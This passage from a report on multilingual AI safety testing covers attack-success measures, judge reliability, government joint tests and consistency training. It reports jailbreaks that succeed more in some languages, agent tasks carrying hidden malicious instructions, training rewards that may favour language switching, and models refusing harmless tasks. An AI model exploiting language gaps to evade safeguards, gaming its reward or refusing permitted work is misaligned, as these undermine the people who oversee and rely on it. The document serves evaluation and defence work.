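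The verdict-change share can reveal differences that don't show up in the rates. Suppose a model complies with 10 of 100 requests in English and 10 of the same 100 in Hindi. The verdict-change share is zero if these are the same ten requests and 20% if none overlap. In the second case, an attacker who tries both languages succeeds with twice as many requests as with either language alone. The joint test found a milder case in Cantonese, where the models gave unacceptable answers about as often as in English, but some requests got unacceptable answers only in English and others only in Cantonese.

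This measure rises with the number of languages, so results from two studies are comparable only if both used the same languages. Some verdicts will also change by chance. If a model had a 10% chance of complying with each request, two runs in English would disagree on 18% of requests on average. Running the English prompts twice gives a baseline for judging the change between languages.

All three measures work for over-refusal too, with refusals of harmless prompts in place of harmful answers.

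### How many prompts are enough?

To compare attack success rates of p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of prompts in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 1% and 3%, this is

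7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

The formula treats the results in the two languages as independent. If the tester uses the same requests in both, and every request that succeeds in English also succeeds in the other language, about 390 requests are enough. Testing many languages raises the number needed, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 20 comparisons raises it from 765 to about 1,460.

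Small samples also exaggerate the worst-language rate. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 3% in all ten languages tested. With 100 prompts per language, the highest measured rate would average about 6% by chance. With 765 prompts, it would average about 4%. Retesting the worst language with new prompts is a sensible precaution.

### How a lenient judge can hide a real gap

If a judge misses more harmful answers in another language than in English, the model can look equally safe in both. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers in each language, where the judge never marks a harmless answer as harmful.

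| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 80 |
| Share the judge catches | 90% | 25% |
| True attack success rate | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Measured attack success rate | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Judge's agreement with fluent reviewers | 99.8% | 94.0% |

The judge's labels shrink the measured gap from 6 points to 0.2, even though the judge agrees with reviewers on 94% of the Telugu answers. Most answers are harmless, so a judge can have high overall agreement while missing most of the harmful ones. Testers should therefore report separately how many harmful answers the judge catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. They also need to check the judge on many harmful answers, and a random sample of 100 Telugu answers would contain only about eight.

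Real judges make this kind of mistake. In the joint test, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. People marked such answers unacceptable, but the judge often passed them. A language offset in the judge's scores could add to the problem.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews how researchers check their AI judges. It searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned AI judges, 33 of which used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three of those 33 papers compared the judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language, but some checked only a few of their languages. One paper built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English.

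Of the other ten papers, two checked only whether the judge's verdicts were consistent, and eight did not check the judge at all. Three of those eight judged answers in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of judge models, so their results don't show whether a judge from another family would have reached different conclusions. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

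The review recommends checking the judge in every language, using human ratings of at least some of the answers. Under its checklist, researchers should also state which languages they did not check, give a margin of error for each, and describe the reviewers' language skills and expertise. Knowing a language may not be enough to judge whether a chemistry answer is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants people with native fluency and technical expertise to grade the highest-risk tests.

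### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have tried many of these methods in joint testing exercises. Their network includes Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The UK AI Security Institute says the first two exercises took place in November 2024 and February 2025. The Australian government published its summary of the third in July 2025.

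| Exercise | Languages | Multilingual test | Disagreement between people and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | General knowledge | Not applicable |
| Second | 10 | Chat prompts on five kinds of harm | Up to 18.9% |
| Third | 9 | 156 agent tasks per language | 15% to 41% |

The first was a pilot. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it used a translated general-knowledge exam, which measures ability and not safety.

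The second exercise, which Vij and colleagues describe, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. On average, human reviewers rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most other languages than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so part of the gap may reflect muddled replies rather than unsafe ones.

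The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of them acceptably. But English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. Japanese and Mandarin have abundant training data, so a tester can't assume that a judge will work in a language just because that language is well resourced.

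The models date from 2024, and the main results come from a single run with few reviewers per language, so the lessons about judging are more useful today than the safety scores.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained hidden malicious instructions or could easily go wrong. On average, one model behaved acceptably on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. A model could fail by refusing a harmless task as well as by doing a harmful one.

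English had a slight advantage overall, which came entirely from the stronger model's results. The exercise was too small to detect modest differences. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, two languages would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the test to have 80% power.

Translating the tools created new problems. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent might get a bad result for reasons unrelated to safety. Also, when the task was in Telugu, one of the models replied in Telugu only about half the time.

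Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Subtracting one fixed amount from every score would therefore make the scores for some languages less accurate. In response to feedback from the previous round, the organizers kept the judges' verdicts out of the reviewers' main worksheet to avoid influencing the reviewers.

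### Testing for a reward that favours switching

Tests of a finished model can't show whether training rewarded it for changing language, so a developer also has to test the reward.

Before training, the developer can keep each prompt the same and score one answer in several versions: in the prompt's language, in English, in another script and in a mixture of languages. The average difference in score between the switched and original versions estimates the incentive to switch. The test set should include both good and flawed answers, because an evaluator may overrate only the flawed ones. Deliberate attacks on the reward, like those in the study of Greek reasoning, can expose flaws that ordinary answers don't reveal.

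During training, the developer can record the language and script of each prompt and answer alongside the reward. Both are needed because script alone does not distinguish romanized Hindi from English. It is best to compare rewards among answers to the same prompt, since a policy might use English more often on easy prompts. Recording needs to start early, because by step 40 of the run that Raj and colleagues studied, no group of answers to the same prompt still contained a mix of scripts.

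The developer should also run the same tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the model switched languages more often as training went on but its answers didn't improve, retraining from an earlier checkpoint with a corrected reward would help show whether the reward was responsible. Checkpoints can also show whether a jailbreak already worked before reinforcement learning, in which case the reward can't be the original cause.

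### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Some researchers train models to give the same answers in every language. Their results show why a consistency score should be reported with an accuracy score.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency by a round trip. Translate an English question into Hindi, sample the model's Hindi answers and translate them back. The model is consistent on that question if

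D(direct English answers, round-trip answers) ≤ ε

Here D measures how much two probability distributions differ, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The full definition also adjusts for one distribution being more spread out than the other. The same condition must hold for the Hindi question.

Their training method, Direct Consistency Optimization (DCO), combines the two distributions. In its simplest form, it aims for

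new probability ∝ English probability × Hindi probability

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.3 in Hindi. Multiplying each answer's probabilities across the two languages gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for A and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.63 and B 0.37 in both languages. The model is now consistent, but if B is correct, its probability of answering correctly in Hindi has fallen from 0.7 to 0.37.

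DCO usually does better than this in practice. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three other methods on three small open models and three sets of questions. Training on all the languages together with DCO improved accuracy and raised consistency by 7 to 20 points in all nine combinations of model and question set. The improvement did not carry over well to other tasks. Training on simple factual statements, for example, barely changed consistency on exam questions.

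Another method, INCLINE, adjusts a model's activations as it answers. In one test, it raised Aya's consistency by 26.5 points but cut its accuracy by 27.2 points, to about the level of random guessing. The model had started choosing the same option letter almost every time. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would refuse with perfect consistency. These studies tested knowledge, so it is unclear how well the training methods would work for refusals.

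### When should answers differ?

Some answers should change with the user's circumstances. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a meal, where the usual answer differs between the United States and Japan. They found that consistency training did not systematically harm answers to multiple-choice questions about local facts. But one model's accuracy in languages other than English fell by 4.3 points on open-ended questions about daily life.

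Refusals can also be worded differently across languages without being less safe. Reviewers in the second joint test noted that the models' refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, since a blunt refusal could seem impolite. A test should therefore check whether the model gave harmful help, rather than search for phrases such as "I can't".

Fluent reviewers can distinguish such differences from failures. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages, three times each. Its Romanian stories shared very little wording with the English ones, which an automated test might flag as a problem. Baluta, a professional language assessor, attributed the difference to Romanian literary style. She found weaknesses elsewhere, including culturally neutral templates where a reader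 might expect local content. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, and the prompts weren't designed to test refusals.

Medicine is a harder case, because both a wrong answer and a poorly adapted one can hurt someone. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) describes two views. The first is that medical facts don't depend on language, so a different answer in Hindi is an error. Most multilingual medical tests rely on this view, since they translate the questions and keep the original answers.

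The other camp points out that guidelines, laws and available treatments vary by country. For osteoporosis, US guidelines use about ten variables to estimate fracture risk, while German-speaking countries use a tool with more than 50. In one study, breastfeeding advice for Indian women lost marks on a medical benchmark because it omitted US federal law.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should be consistent across languages or adapted to the culture associated with each language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country favoured adapting them. Medical professionals were divided, with 65% favouring consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German result was clearly different from an even split. Language-technology researchers were also divided.

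The survey's forced choice may exaggerate the conflict. A doctor could want the same explanation of how a drug works in every language but different advice on cancer screening in different countries. Bui and colleagues found no studies of which approach leads to better outcomes for patients. AI models were poor substitutes for the professionals surveyed, since 11 models playing medical professionals chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the real ones.

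Much of the disagreement comes from using language as a stand-in for location. A question in Spanish might come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. A better test would vary language and location separately. If a user says she lives in Germany, she should get the same screening advice whether she asks in German, Turkish or English. If she asks in German but says she lives in the United States, the advice should follow US guidelines. When the answer depends on location and the prompt doesn't give one, the model could ask where the user lives or explain that guidelines differ by country.
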